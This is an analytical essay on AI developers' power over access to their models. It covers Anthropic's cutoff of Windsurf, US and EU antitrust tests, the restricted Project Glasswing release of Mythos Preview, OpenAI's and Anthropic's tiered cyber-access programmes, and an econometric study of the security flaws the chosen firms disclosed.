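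Some invented numbers show when such a supplier gains by refusing. Suppose Anthropic earns 10 dollars a month on each Windsurf user through model fees, and would earn 40 dollars on each Claude Code subscriber. If it cuts Windsurf off and a fraction *d* of the users switch to Claude Code, it loses 10 dollars per user and gains 40*d*. Refusing pays if

$$40d > 10, \quad \text{or} \quad d > 0.25.$$

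Fewer than a quarter of users would probably switch, because Windsurf offers Gemini and Cursor sells Claude. But when computing capacity is short, Anthropic can sell what Windsurf would have used to another customer at the same margin, so it loses nothing by refusing Windsurf and gains if even one user switches. A shortage therefore doesn't prove that the motive was innocent, because it also removes the cost of refusing out of self-interest.

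Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use its services "to build a competing product or service" without its approval, which on a literal reading covers Cursor. Google and OpenAI have narrower bans on using their services or outputs to develop competing models. In January 2026 Anthropic blocked xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which had been using Claude through Cursor. By May Anthropic was renting computing capacity from SpaceX and xAI, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, so each side now depended on the other.

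In *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, Barnett (2026) argues that partnerships between technology platforms and AI developers are most likely an efficient division of labour, in which one side supplies money and computing and the other builds models and applications. That is a fair defence of Amazon's investment in Anthropic, but a weaker defence of a developer that sells both models and applications, because its customers are also trying to build applications. Even so, programmers liked Claude Code, and Brookings sees no sense in banning developers from making applications, though it wants a rule against unreasonable discrimination between customers.

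### The American freedom to refuse

Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on monopolies, applies only to a firm that has monopoly power, or is close to getting it, and gains or keeps it by anticompetitive conduct. Anthropic would probably win on the question of market power. Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor, put Anthropic's share of business spending on model access in 2025 at 40%, against 27% for OpenAI and 21% for Google. The law firm Farella Braun + Martel reads a classic case against the aluminium producer Alcoa as requiring a market share of at least 65% for monopoly power.

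Even a monopolist can usually choose its customers. The best-known exception is *Aspen Skiing* (1985). According to the Department of Justice, a company that ran three of the four ski areas in Aspen, Colorado, broke the law by refusing to keep cooperating with the owner of the fourth, with whom it had sold a joint lift ticket.

The U.S. Supreme Court kept that exception small in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004). Verizon, a telephone company that federal law obliged to share its network, had allegedly filled its rivals' orders late to drive away their customers. The Court ruled that this did not amount to an antitrust claim and placed *Aspen* "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. *Aspen* was unusual because the ski company had ended a voluntary arrangement, turned down its own retail price, and refused a rival something that it already sold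 to the public. Together, these facts suggested that it was giving up short-term profit to weaken a competitor.

Windsurf's complaint about the older models looks much like *Aspen*. Anthropic had voluntarily supplied Windsurf with those models, still sold them to others, and turned Windsurf away though it was ready to pay. The complaint about being refused Claude 4 on launch day is weaker because Anthropic had never supplied Windsurf with that model, although a court might consider their earlier dealings. Anthropic could respond to both complaints that it had no spare computing capacity, so it gave up no profit by serving other customers instead.

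Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, thinks such claims are more viable than defendants suggest. *Antitrust for the AI Era* (Kanter 2026) cites *Viamedia* (2020), in which an appeals court rejected Comcast's argument that *Trinko* had put an end to them. A plaintiff would still have to prove monopoly power, which is hard while several developers sell comparable models.

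Some lower courts have also recognised an "essential facilities" doctrine, under which a monopolist must share something that competitors need and cannot reasonably build themselves. The Supreme Court has never adopted it, and held in *Trinko* that it serves no purpose where access exists. Windsurf could still get Claude through its users' keys and, in limited amounts, from other suppliers. JD Supra's *Ninth Circuit Affirms Defeat Of Heart Rate Data Monopolization Claims* describes a ruling that rejected an essential facilities claim by a company that had lost access to data from an old heart-rate algorithm.

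The Supreme Court's 1973 ruling against the power company Otter Tail shows how a court might treat a shortage of computing. Otter Tail refused to sell wholesale electricity to towns that wanted to run their own systems, arguing that it needed its lines for its own customers. The Court found no engineering obstacle to the sales. A developer in Anthropic's position would have to show that it was really short of computing, and in 2025 it probably could have.

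Competition between developers may not be enough to limit this power. Ramzanali and Rajan describe a possible "serial monopoly", in which each new leader enjoys monopoly benefits for the few months after a major release. Yearly market shares would not reveal this pattern. A restricted release could create such a monopoly, but *Aspen* is a poor fit because the developer has never sold the model to the public or supplied it to the firms it turns away. American law therefore offers the least help when the capability gap is widest and the developer has the most leverage.

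### The European test

EU law forbids a firm to abuse a dominant position, and it is more favorable to the excluded firm once dominance is established. The older rule comes from *Bronner* (1998), in which a newspaper publisher refused to let a competitor use its home-delivery network. The refusal could be abusive only if access was indispensable, with "no actual or potential substitute" (quoted in Arnold & Porter, 2025). Windsurf would fail that test because it had access to Gemini.

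In February 2025 the EU's highest court relaxed the rule for platforms that a dominant firm has built for others to use. Google had refused to make an app for finding car-charging stations work with Android Auto, its system for using phone apps on a car's screen. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025) that such a refusal can be abusive even if the app can survive without the platform, as long as access would make the app more attractive to consumers. The platform's owner can justify a refusal by showing that access would compromise the platform's security or integrity, or is technically impossible. Vandenborre, Frese and colleagues (2025) write in *CJEU Ruling Supports Third-Party Access to Dominant Digital Platforms* that it is likely to be unlawful for a dominant company to open an asset to third parties and later hinder particular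 ones.

A model that a developer sells through an API looks very much like a platform built for others, and Claude 4 plainly made coding tools more attractive. But Windsurf would not have been dealing with a dominant supplier. Under the European Commission's guidance, dominance is unlikely below a 40% market share, which is about the share Menlo estimated for Anthropic at the end of 2025, and the top coding models were close in quality. If one developer's model became much better than its rivals, a European claim over a refusal of launch-day access could become serious. The developer might then argue that it had withheld the model from some applicants for safety reasons, and a court would have to decide how far the security defence extends beyond the platform itself.

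### Cases so far

No court or competition authority appears to have ruled on a developer's refusal to supply a model. The closest decision concerns access to WhatsApp. In October 2025 Meta barred rival AI assistants from WhatsApp's business interface, leaving only its own. It let them back in March 2026 for a fee, which the European Commission considered equivalent to a ban. On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access while it investigates. *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) describes the ban as a refusal of access to infrastructure "developed for and previously open to third parties". That would also describe what Anthropic did with the older Claude models, if Anthropic were dominant.

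American inquiries have concentrated on chips and distribution. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) reports that the FTC is investigating whether Arm, which licenses processor designs, is exploiting its control of them while competing in data-centre chips. This is the same conflict of interest at another level of the industry. The Justice Department is looking into Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models. AI users in Florida and California have also sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, but over an alleged agreement to slow AI development, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*.

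Even a good legal claim might come too late to matter. Windsurf had Claude 4 back in less than two months, while the Commission's order against Meta came almost eight months after the original ban. Even that order was an emergency measure, of a kind the Commission had used only once before under its current rules.

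## Project Glasswing and the vetting of cyber defenders

In 2025 Anthropic refused Windsurf a model that it was selling to Windsurf's competitors. Ten months later, on 7 April 2026, it announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model to that point, and gave access to only about 50 organisations. Anthropic named this restricted release Project Glasswing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, described the aim as preparing defences against cyberattacks.

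Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model. Anthropic attributes its hacking ability to its skill with code, since a model that can understand and change complex software can also find the weak points in it. By launch day it had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers.

### Who got in

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners. Three are cloud companies (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), two design chips (Nvidia and Broadcom) and two sell security products (CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks). The others are Apple, the network-equipment maker Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that "build or maintain critical software infrastructure" also got access to the model, but Anthropic did not name them.

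Participants paid $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $125 per million tokens of output. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits to cover their use, and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Shared equally among 50 organisations, the credits would come to $2 million each, enough for 16 billion tokens of output. Price therefore had little effect on who used Mythos Preview. When places are scarce and nearly free, as these were, a developer could ask for favours in return for them.

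On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the new group covered industries with little presence in the first one, such as power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. It also gives the fullest account of the selection criteria. A successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and Anthropic estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

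These criteria narrowed the field but left Anthropic a great deal of discretion in choosing 200 organisations. Anthropic did not publish its estimates or explain how it ranked the organisations that passed. The 200 were a tiny fraction of the hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers that Anthropic, in the same announcement, wrote would probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

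Anthropic did not list the June additions either. SecurityWeek found several that had announced they had joined, including the security companies Dragos, Tenable and Netskope, the telecoms company BT, the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi and Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also joined. Without a full list, outsiders cannot check whom Anthropic preferred. Keeping the list private is reasonable in one respect, since anyone who wants to steal access to the model would start with the organisations that have it, but Anthropic evidently let members publicise their own places.

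### Lobbying for a place

Organisations spent the two months after the launch lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, which described security companies, researchers and operators of critical infrastructure as "scrambling". Axios argued that competitive advantage in cybersecurity used to come from talent, data and infrastructure, and now also comes from access to models.

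The lobbying Axios reported is good evidence that applicants depended on Anthropic, but weaker evidence that they offered it favours. Lobbying could mean a water company explaining how many homes rely on its control software, or a bank hinting at a larger contract. Axios did not report what anyone offered, and Anthropic has not published how many organisations it turned down.

### The argument for defenders first

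The best argument for choosing who gets a model first is that a patch protects people who never had access. If an engineer at the Linux Foundation uses Mythos Preview to find a flaw in Linux and publishes a fix, every company that runs Linux can install it. If everybody gets the model on the same day, criminals can look for the same flaw while the engineer is still testing the fix. Microsoft's early use of GPT-4 in Bing mainly helped Microsoft, but early access to a tool for finding flaws can help a maintainer's competitors and customers almost as much as the maintainer.

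In their paper on differential access for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, Ee and colleagues would give access first to makers of widely used software, because securing one of these companies does more good than securing any one of its customers. Their example is SolarWinds. Attackers hid malicious code in a routine update to its network-management software, which led to breaches at 18,000 organisations.

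Their method begins with a specific goal, such as reducing flaws in open-source libraries. The developer then rates possible recipients on criticality and maturity. Criticality is how much depends on the organisation, judged by its market share, global reach and the number of businesses and governments that rely on it. Maturity is how well the organisation can protect and use the model. Every recipient should also meet a minimum standard: no history of malicious behaviour, no major regulatory violations, controls over how staff use AI, and a record of resolving security incidents.

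Organisations that score high on both scales are "keystone defenders". In one of the paper's sample schemes, a developer convenes a small, trusted group of them to find and fix flaws, which is very close to what Anthropic did eleven months later. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), who co-wrote the paper, note the resemblance in *Beyond Glasswing* and point out that they had suggested Apple, CrowdStrike and Linux as members of such a coalition.

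The paper gives equal priority to organisations that are critical but poorly equipped, such as many energy and water companies. These organisations need help with staffing and security before a powerful model is useful to them. None of the eleven launch partners fits that description, though some of the June additions may. Ee and Kraprayoon describe the first cohort as heavily weighted toward large US firms.

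Limiting early access to selected partners creates problems even when the developer chooses well. Recipients become targets for thieves. Defenders left out fall behind any attacker who steals the model or builds an equivalent, a situation Ee and colleagues call an "offensive overhang". Small security firms and independent researchers lose the chance to contribute. A tiered scheme can also widen the gap between rich and poor organisations, and Ee and colleagues warn that unclear or unfair tiers might invite legal action.

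The argument also depends on whether defenders can fix flaws within the lead time. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, while Ee and Kraprayoon put the usual lag of open-weight models, which anyone can download, at about eight months. Finding flaws is now quicker than fixing them. Developers must test each patch for conflicts, and the organisations that run the software must then install it without interrupting their services. If that takes longer than the lead, attackers can exploit flaws that defenders have found but not yet fixed.

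Public benefit is also a weaker justification for giving access to some partners than to others. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and what they learn from the model may improve those products as well as the safety of the internet. A rival security vendor without access might see Glasswing much as Bing's competitors saw Bing's early access to GPT-4.

### Investors, resellers and customers on the list

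Six of the eleven launch partners had invested in Anthropic or agreed to do so: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Cisco and JPMorganChase. Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to 10 billion dollars, and Anthropic named Cisco and JPMorganChase as participants in its funding rounds of March 2025 and February 2026. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also resell Claude through their clouds. Glasswing members could use Mythos Preview through those clouds, so these three partners could earn money from the others' access.

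| Launch partner | Investor in Anthropic | Other known business with Anthropic | Keystone example in Ee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | Yes | Resells Claude, supplies computing | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Resells Claude, supplies computing | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Resells Claude, offers it in Copilot | Yes |
| Nvidia | Yes | Makes chips that Anthropic uses | No |
| Cisco | Yes | No large contract known | Yes |
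| JPMorganChase | Yes | Offers Claude to its staff | No |
| Apple | None known | Supports Claude in its programming tool, Xcode | Yes |
| Broadcom | None known | Supplies chips for Anthropic's computing | No |
| CrowdStrike | None known | No large contract known | Yes |
| Palo Alto Networks | None known | Uses Claude for programming | No |
| Linux Foundation | None known | Hosts a technical standard that Anthropic donated | Yes (as Linux) |

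Few of these organisations publish what they spend on Claude, so it is hard to tell which are large customers. But the overlap is striking enough that a critic could fairly ask whether Anthropic was rewarding its backers.

The last column shows why the overlap does not prove it. The paper was written outside Anthropic almost a year before the launch, and its examples of keystone defenders include seven of the eleven partners. The reasons it gives are unrelated to Anthropic's finances. Apple had 2.35 billion active devices and Microsoft more than 1.4 billion. Amazon had about 30% of the market for cloud infrastructure, and Linux ran 63% of servers. Companies of that size are also the ones with billions to invest in an AI developer and a cloud on which to sell its models, so a developer that cared only about security would have chosen many of the same partners.

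The investors were four of the seven partners that the paper used as examples and two of the four that it did not, so they were not concentrated among the harder choices either.

A slightly sharper test looks at who was missing. The paper's commercial and non-profit examples, leaving out FireEye, which had split up in 2021, come to nine: Amazon, Apple, Cisco, Cloudflare, CrowdStrike, Google, Linux, Microsoft and Oracle. Anthropic named all four of its investors in this group at launch, but only three of the other five. It left out Cloudflare and Oracle. If it had dropped two of the nine at random, the chance that both would be non-investors is

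$$\frac{\binom{5}{2}}{\binom{9}{2}} = \frac{10}{36} \approx 28\%.$$

This pattern would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time, so it is no basis for an accusation. Cloudflare and Oracle may also have been among the 40 organisations that Anthropic did not name.

JPMorganChase's selection is the hardest to explain by how widely a partner's software is used, because it is a bank. It had also invested in Anthropic only two months before the launch. Security could also explain this choice, since JPMorganChase is the largest bank in the United States, and Ee and Kraprayoon report that the US Treasury urged major banks to test their systems before Mythos became public. It would help to know whether other large banks asked for access in April and what Anthropic told them.

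### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be a list of every organisation that Anthropic considered, including those it refused. To illustrate how to read such a list, suppose that 120 organisations ask for access and 20 of them have financial ties to the developer. If the developer admits 12 of those 20 (60%) but only 16 of the other 100 (16%), organisations with ties seem almost four times as likely to get in.

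Now suppose that the developer admits only firms that maintain critical software, and that 15 of the 20 firms with ties do, compared with 20 of the other 100.

| | Maintain critical software | Admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Financial ties | 15 | 12 (80%) |
| No ties | 20 | 16 (80%) |

Among firms that matter equally to security, those with ties to the developer are admitted at the same rate as those without. The overall gap arises entirely because firms with ties are more likely to matter to security. If the developer had admitted 14 of the 15 with ties and 8 of the 20 without, favouritism would be the better explanation. The comparison works only if someone other than the developer judges which software is critical, because a biased developer could overrate the importance of its investors' software.

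If firms regularly got access soon after investing or signing a large contract, with no change in their importance to security, that would also suggest Anthropic was granting access as a favour. Written scores from before the selection would be evidence against this, provided that Anthropic followed them. An auditor could check the dates and the scores without publishing the members' names.

### The commercial reading

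Anthropic could also have had selfish reasons for restricting the model, which had little to do with who received access. An April 2026 article in The Economist, *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are locking up their latest models*, suggested three: computing capacity was scarce, a restricted model is harder to copy, and withholding it gives a developer leverage over companies that build applications.

Capacity is the most plausible of these for the first two months. Lee (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* that sceptics wondered whether Anthropic could not serve everyone who would want Mythos, and that the suspicion grew as its service became unreliable. Anthropic said its motive was purely safety. On 9 June, nine weeks after the launch, it announced a public model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, which blocks high-risk requests about hacking and biology.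 By then the input price had fallen from 25 to 10 dollars per million tokens. The timing and the lower price are as consistent with Anthropic needing more computing power or a cheaper model as with it needing two months to build the safeguards.

The timing of Fable 5's announcement slightly favours the sceptics. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release of Mythos-level capabilities. A week later it announced Fable 5 with deliberately crude safeguards, which pass suspect requests, including some legitimate security work, to an older model. If crude safeguards were good enough in June, Anthropic might have been able to release something similar earlier, but nobody outside the company knows how long they took to build and test.

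Competitors can copy a better model by distillation, which means training a cheaper model on its outputs. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* argues that Anthropic and OpenAI have lost tens of billions of dollars building models that open-source competitors, mainly Chinese, distil soon after release. A vetted group of 50 is much easier to monitor than the public. Preventing distillation may have added to the appeal of a restricted release, but after nine weeks Fable 5 gave copiers most of the outputs they could want, and only those on hacking and biology stayed protected.

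In the longer term, restricted access could hurt companies that build applications on these models. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that developers who keep their best models to themselves could build the best products, whereas broad availability lets everyone compete. It adds that hoarding would probably destroy developers' revenue from API customers. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst quoted in Willison (2026), says developers recover much of the cost of training in the first few months of broad release, before competition lowers their margins. If so, each week of restriction loses the developer money, which makes a commercial motive less likely unless the developer lacks the computing power to serve more customers anyway.

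The best support for the worry about application makers comes from the security market. On 21 August Anthropic put Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, into Claude Security, its code-scanning product. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says that the model was "coming soon" to its partners' security tools. Anthropic makes the same safety argument for its own product and its partners' tools, which is that a customer who receives only a list of patches has little chance to steer the model toward an attack. That argument is sound, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic's product went first. Anthropic's engineers may just have been able to add the model to their own product more quickly, but security vendors now face the problem that Cursor faced with Claude Code.

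Commercial motives explain OpenAI's restrictions poorly. OpenAI had already released GPT-5.5 to the public when it restricted a version for security work in May, and it said the restricted version was hardly more capable than the public one. Restricting it saved little computing power and gave little protection against copying.

### OpenAI lets defenders apply

Since early 2026 OpenAI has run a vetted access programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders* reports that the company added more tiers for users willing to authenticate themselves. OpenAI reasoned that risk depends on who uses a model and how, as well as on what the model can do.

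OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows what each level of access changed, using a flaw in a popular tool for building websites as an example. The public GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw, and offered safer help such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. With Trusted Access, the same model wrote the exploit so that a defender could check whether a patch worked, but it would not run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for a smaller group of defenders of critical infrastructure, built a program to run the exploit against a live website and tested it on a practice server.

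OpenAI said that it had trained this version mainly to refuse less, so the early-access partners were getting permission more than ability. The same can be true at Anthropic. On CyScenarioBench, a test of hacking skill, Anthropic reports that the generally available Claude Opus 5.5 scores 67.6% with its safeguards removed, compared with 61.7% for the restricted Mythos 5.1. For a security firm, the difference between having early access and not having it is often which requests the developer allows.

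Cisco, a Glasswing launch partner, also endorsed OpenAI's programme, as did Intel, SentinelOne and Snyk. SentinelOne competes with CrowdStrike and was not a named Glasswing partner. OpenAI gave it a partial substitute, which weakens Anthropic's leverage over it. Cisco, however, appears on both lists, which is a small example of different developers favouring the same large firms.

OpenAI now runs the programme as Daybreak, which has two tiers. Companies, governments and individuals aged 18 or over can apply for Daybreak Blue, which relaxes some models' refusals for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red is for approved organisations that carry out authorised attacks to test defences, although a few individuals have access as exceptions. Using GPT-6.2 Astra with reduced refusals requires Red, and using GPT-6 Cyber requires Red and a further approval.

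OpenAI says it considers identity, trust, risk, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last criterion could justify almost any preference for a large company over a small one. OpenAI also has a useful rule that a contract or purchase alone does not guarantee access. Individuals need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key for signing in, and the programme is not open in every region.

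### Anthropic follows

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program started as a simple form for customers to use when safeguards blocked their legitimate work. Until autumn 2026 it relaxed safeguards only on the Opus and Sonnet models, while organisations got access to Mythos through Glasswing. On 6 October Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three tiers that all include Mythos 5.1. A Korean summary on a programmers' forum, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), describes the change as a merger of Glasswing with the older programme. Organisations that Anthropic had not chosen in April therefore waited six months for a published way to apply for a Mythos model.

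The same route covers Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. It is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2, with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists starting prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost. Life scientists apply through a separate programme.

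Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out who can join each tier. The Defense Access tier covers work such as responding to incidents and confirming that a suspected flaw is real. It is open to individuals, including volunteers who maintain open-source software. Individuals must show a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number and confirm that they have certain security controls. An independent researcher on an ordinary paid plan can now apply for a stronger model than the one Apple and Microsoft received in April.

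Red Team Access is for organisations that test defences by attacking them, and it allows each one up to 75 users. A security firm can qualify with one recognised form of proof, such as a testing accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without any of these must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers, publish information about its services and supply a recent client reference, contract or test report. These requirements are demanding for a start-up, but it can read them and work toward them, which no firm could do with Glasswing.

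| | Project Glasswing, April to June 2026 | OpenAI's Daybreak | Anthropic's programme since October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Way in | Anthropic chose, with no public application | Application | Application |
| Individuals | No published route | Blue tier | Defense Access |
| Published evidence requirements | General criteria only | General factors, plus account-security rules for individuals | Detailed lists by tier |
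| Target for a decision | None published | None published | Two days for Defense, two weeks for Red Team, none for Specialized |
| After a refusal | No published procedure | Another attempt if OpenAI offers one | New application after seven days |

Written requirements leave less room for favours. A reviewer with two days to check an ID and a description of someone's work has little opportunity to ask for an investment, and an applicant with the right certificate has little reason to offer one. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's account, a procedural check on power requires known rules that reliably control a decision, and Anthropic's lists come much closer to this than Glasswing did.

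Rejected applicants learn very little about why they failed. OpenAI says that its support staff cannot override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. Anthropic promises to email a decision and advises refused applicants to return with stronger evidence, but it doesn't promise to give reasons. Neither company offers an appeal to anyone outside the company. Reapplying after a week is a fair remedy for a missing document, but it does little for an applicant who met the requirements and suspects that the reviewer was wrong.

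Members can also lose access. OpenAI removed some Daybreak Blue users because of a technical fault in its verification process, then apologised and told them to reapply, with no guarantee of success. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" when it sees activity that violates its policies. A security team that has rebuilt its work around one of these models depends on decisions it cannot contest. Its position is closer to Pettit's idea of domination than that of a user of an ordinary preview.

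Anthropic keeps most of its discretion over companies that want to sell security services built on Claude. Membership of the programme covers only an organisation's own systems. Each service or product for customers needs separate approval, and Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves. Daybreak also excludes customer-facing use and directs vendors to a separate partner programme. These rules have a clear safety purpose, since a reseller could give unvetted people access to a dangerous model. They also let each developer decide which security companies may build on its strongest models, in a market where it sells its own products.

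The highest tier, Specialized Access, is for testing systems such as power grids, aircraft controls and transfers between banks, and allows at most 25 users per organisation. Anthropic sets no target time for a decision because it reviews every applicant "in depth in collaboration with the US government".

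## What early access did for the chosen firms

Anthropic chose the first members of Project Glasswing in private, but some of what the members did with Mythos Preview is public because software companies publish the security flaws they fix. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, used those records to estimate how many more flaws members disclosed, how researchers without the model responded, and whether attacks fell. The paper provides the most direct measurement so far of what a restricted release did for its recipients.

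### The public record of software flaws

A researcher who finds a flaw in a program normally tells its maker privately and waits, often for 90 days, before publishing it, so that the maker can prepare a fix before attackers learn the details. Once public, the flaw has an entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), an international list that identifies the product and often the finder. Other databases add a severity score. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the security firm VulnCheck each keep a catalogue of flaws that attackers have used.

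Mosk analysed 177,104 flaws published between January 2024 and October 2026. He counted 13 firms as having access: the 11 outside launch partners, Anthropic, and IBM, which announced in May that it had joined.

For comparison, he needed firms that never had the model. Many Western firms got it later, and Anthropic has not published their names, so he used 267 Chinese firms. Anthropic's terms have barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models since September 2025. Five of the 267 firms, including the router maker Tenda and the phone maker Huawei, account for about two thirds of the group's flaws. He also tested adding nine Russian firms, which Anthropic bars too. This did not change the result, as they had published only ten flaws in the year he studied.

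### How the estimate works

The chosen firms would probably have disclosed more flaws in 2026 even without Mythos, since other AI tools were improving too. A difference-in-differences estimate is meant to remove that background growth by comparing the change in the group that got access with the change over the same period in a group that did not.

Mosk's own averages show how this works. In the six months before the launch, a chosen firm disclosed 29.2 flaws a month on average. Once it had access, the average rose to 115.5. All the Chinese firms together went from 157.2 flaws a month to 192.7. If the chosen firms would otherwise have grown in the same proportion as the Chinese ones, then access multiplied their disclosures by

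$$\frac{115.5 / 29.2}{192.7 / 157.2} = \frac{3.96}{1.23} \approx 3.2.$$

Microsoft and Google dominate this calculation, because together they published roughly 70% of the extra flaws. Mosk's main estimate therefore uses logarithms, so that a firm going from 10 flaws to 20 counts about as much as one going from 100 to 200:

$$\log(1 + N_{it}) = \alpha_i + \delta_t + \beta \,(\text{Glasswing}_i \times \text{Post}_t) + \varepsilon_{it}$$

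Here *N* is the number of flaws that firm *i* disclosed in month *t*, α accounts for each firm's usual level, δ accounts for whatever changed for every firm that month, and ε is random variation. The effect of access is β, which applies only to the chosen firms after they got the model. Mosk estimated β at 0.784. Since $e^{0.784} \approx 2.19$, the chosen firms disclosed about 120% more flaws than they would have at the Chinese firms' rate of growth, or about 36 more per firm each month. Ordinary statistical tests can exaggerate certainty with only 13 chosen firms, but the result also passed several tests designed for small groups.

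The extra flaws included more serious ones. The number of high-impact flaws, which can do more damage than the median flaw, rose by about 150%, and the number that an attacker can use over the internet without a password roughly doubled. The chosen firms' own security teams went from finding about 4 flaws a month per firm to 32, which suggests that the model found new flaws. The firms do not seem to have been clearing a backlog, since the number of flaws that had waited more than 90 days for publication did not increase.

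### How much of the rise came from early access

Anthropic chose some of the largest software makers in the world as partners. They have more engineers and money than a Chinese router company, so they might have pulled ahead even without early access. Mosk found no statistically significant difference in trend before the launch partners got access, and the effect disappeared when he reran the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier. He also repeated the estimate with different comparison groups and controls.

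| Comparison | Extra disclosures by the chosen firms |
|---|---|
| All 267 Chinese firms | 120% |
| Only the 27 Chinese technology firms that Mosk identified by name | 90% |
| Chinese firms, allowing the chosen firms their own long-run trend | 99% |
| Chinese firms, allowing for access to Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms, up to May 2026 | 40% |

The Opus 4.6 row matters most for the Chinese comparison. Anthropic made that model generally available in February, two months before Glasswing, but Chinese firms could not use it either. The 120% figure therefore combines the benefit of early access to Mythos with the benefit of access to Anthropic's ordinary products. When Mosk separated the two, the effect of Mythos was about half as large.

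The 26 large non-Chinese firms, which include Oracle, Adobe, Intel and nine security vendors, are closer to the firms that Anthropic could have chosen in April but didn't. The estimated rise relative to these firms is about 40%, but it is imprecise, with a conventional 95% range from a fall of 5% to a rise of just over 100%. The estimate is also probably too low, because some of the 26 already had the model. Zscaler (2026), one of the security vendors, announced on 21 April that it had Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported on 22 May that Cloudflare, another of the 26, had used the model to find 2,000 bugs, so Cloudflare was among the partners that Anthropic did not name at launch.

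The comparison with non-Chinese firms also stops in May, before the June expansion, so it covers only two months. The effect relative to Chinese firms was modest in those months too, at roughly 27% and then 68%. Most of the doubling came later, when about 150 more organisations had access. But firms often wait 90 days before publishing flaws, so many of those they disclosed in July were probably found in April.

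Another difficulty is that Chinese law has, since 2021, required companies to report flaws to a ministry within two days, and it restricts what they can share abroad. Mosk's method allows for a permanent difference in disclosure, but if China had become stricter after the launch, the chosen firms would have looked better than they were. He found little sign of this, as Chinese vendors' own publications rose from 46 flaws a month to 62 and outside researchers became more active on Chinese products. He could not rule out that the authorities withheld flaws from every public database.

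The research group Epoch AI made a simpler count of serious flaws published by 21 notable organisations. It found about 1,550 in June 2026 and 2,500 in July, compared with a monthly record of about 490 before Anthropic announced Mythos. This confirms that the increase was large, but the count mixes launch partners such as Microsoft with other firms such as Samsung and SAP, and Epoch notes that more people had also started looking for bugs. According to Mosk's data, Oracle averaged about 720 flaws a month from June to September, more than any of the 13 chosen firms.

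The records seldom show which tool found a flaw. VulnCheck observed a 563% increase in disclosures for Google's Chrome browser but had no firm confirmation of the cause. In an early check, summarised on daily.dev, one of its researchers found only one CVE entry that named Glasswing.

### Whether users became safer

Patches also protect people who never had access to the model, and Anthropic claims reduced risk for "billions of end users". This protection requires the software's maker to fix the flaw and the user to install the fix, ideally before an attacker finds the flaw.

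The chosen firms kept up with repairs on the flaws they disclosed. Mosk used data from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' reports to software makers and records how long each fix takes. He found that the chosen firms got no slower, and he could rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions still took a median of one day to pass fixes on to their users.

These figures leave out unfixed flaws, and there may be many. Anthropic reported that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws after a month. Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month, of all severities, from his 13 firms. The numbers aren't directly comparable, since flaws in a company's internal systems often never get a CVE entry, but the gap is wide enough that firms may be finding flaws faster than they can fix them.

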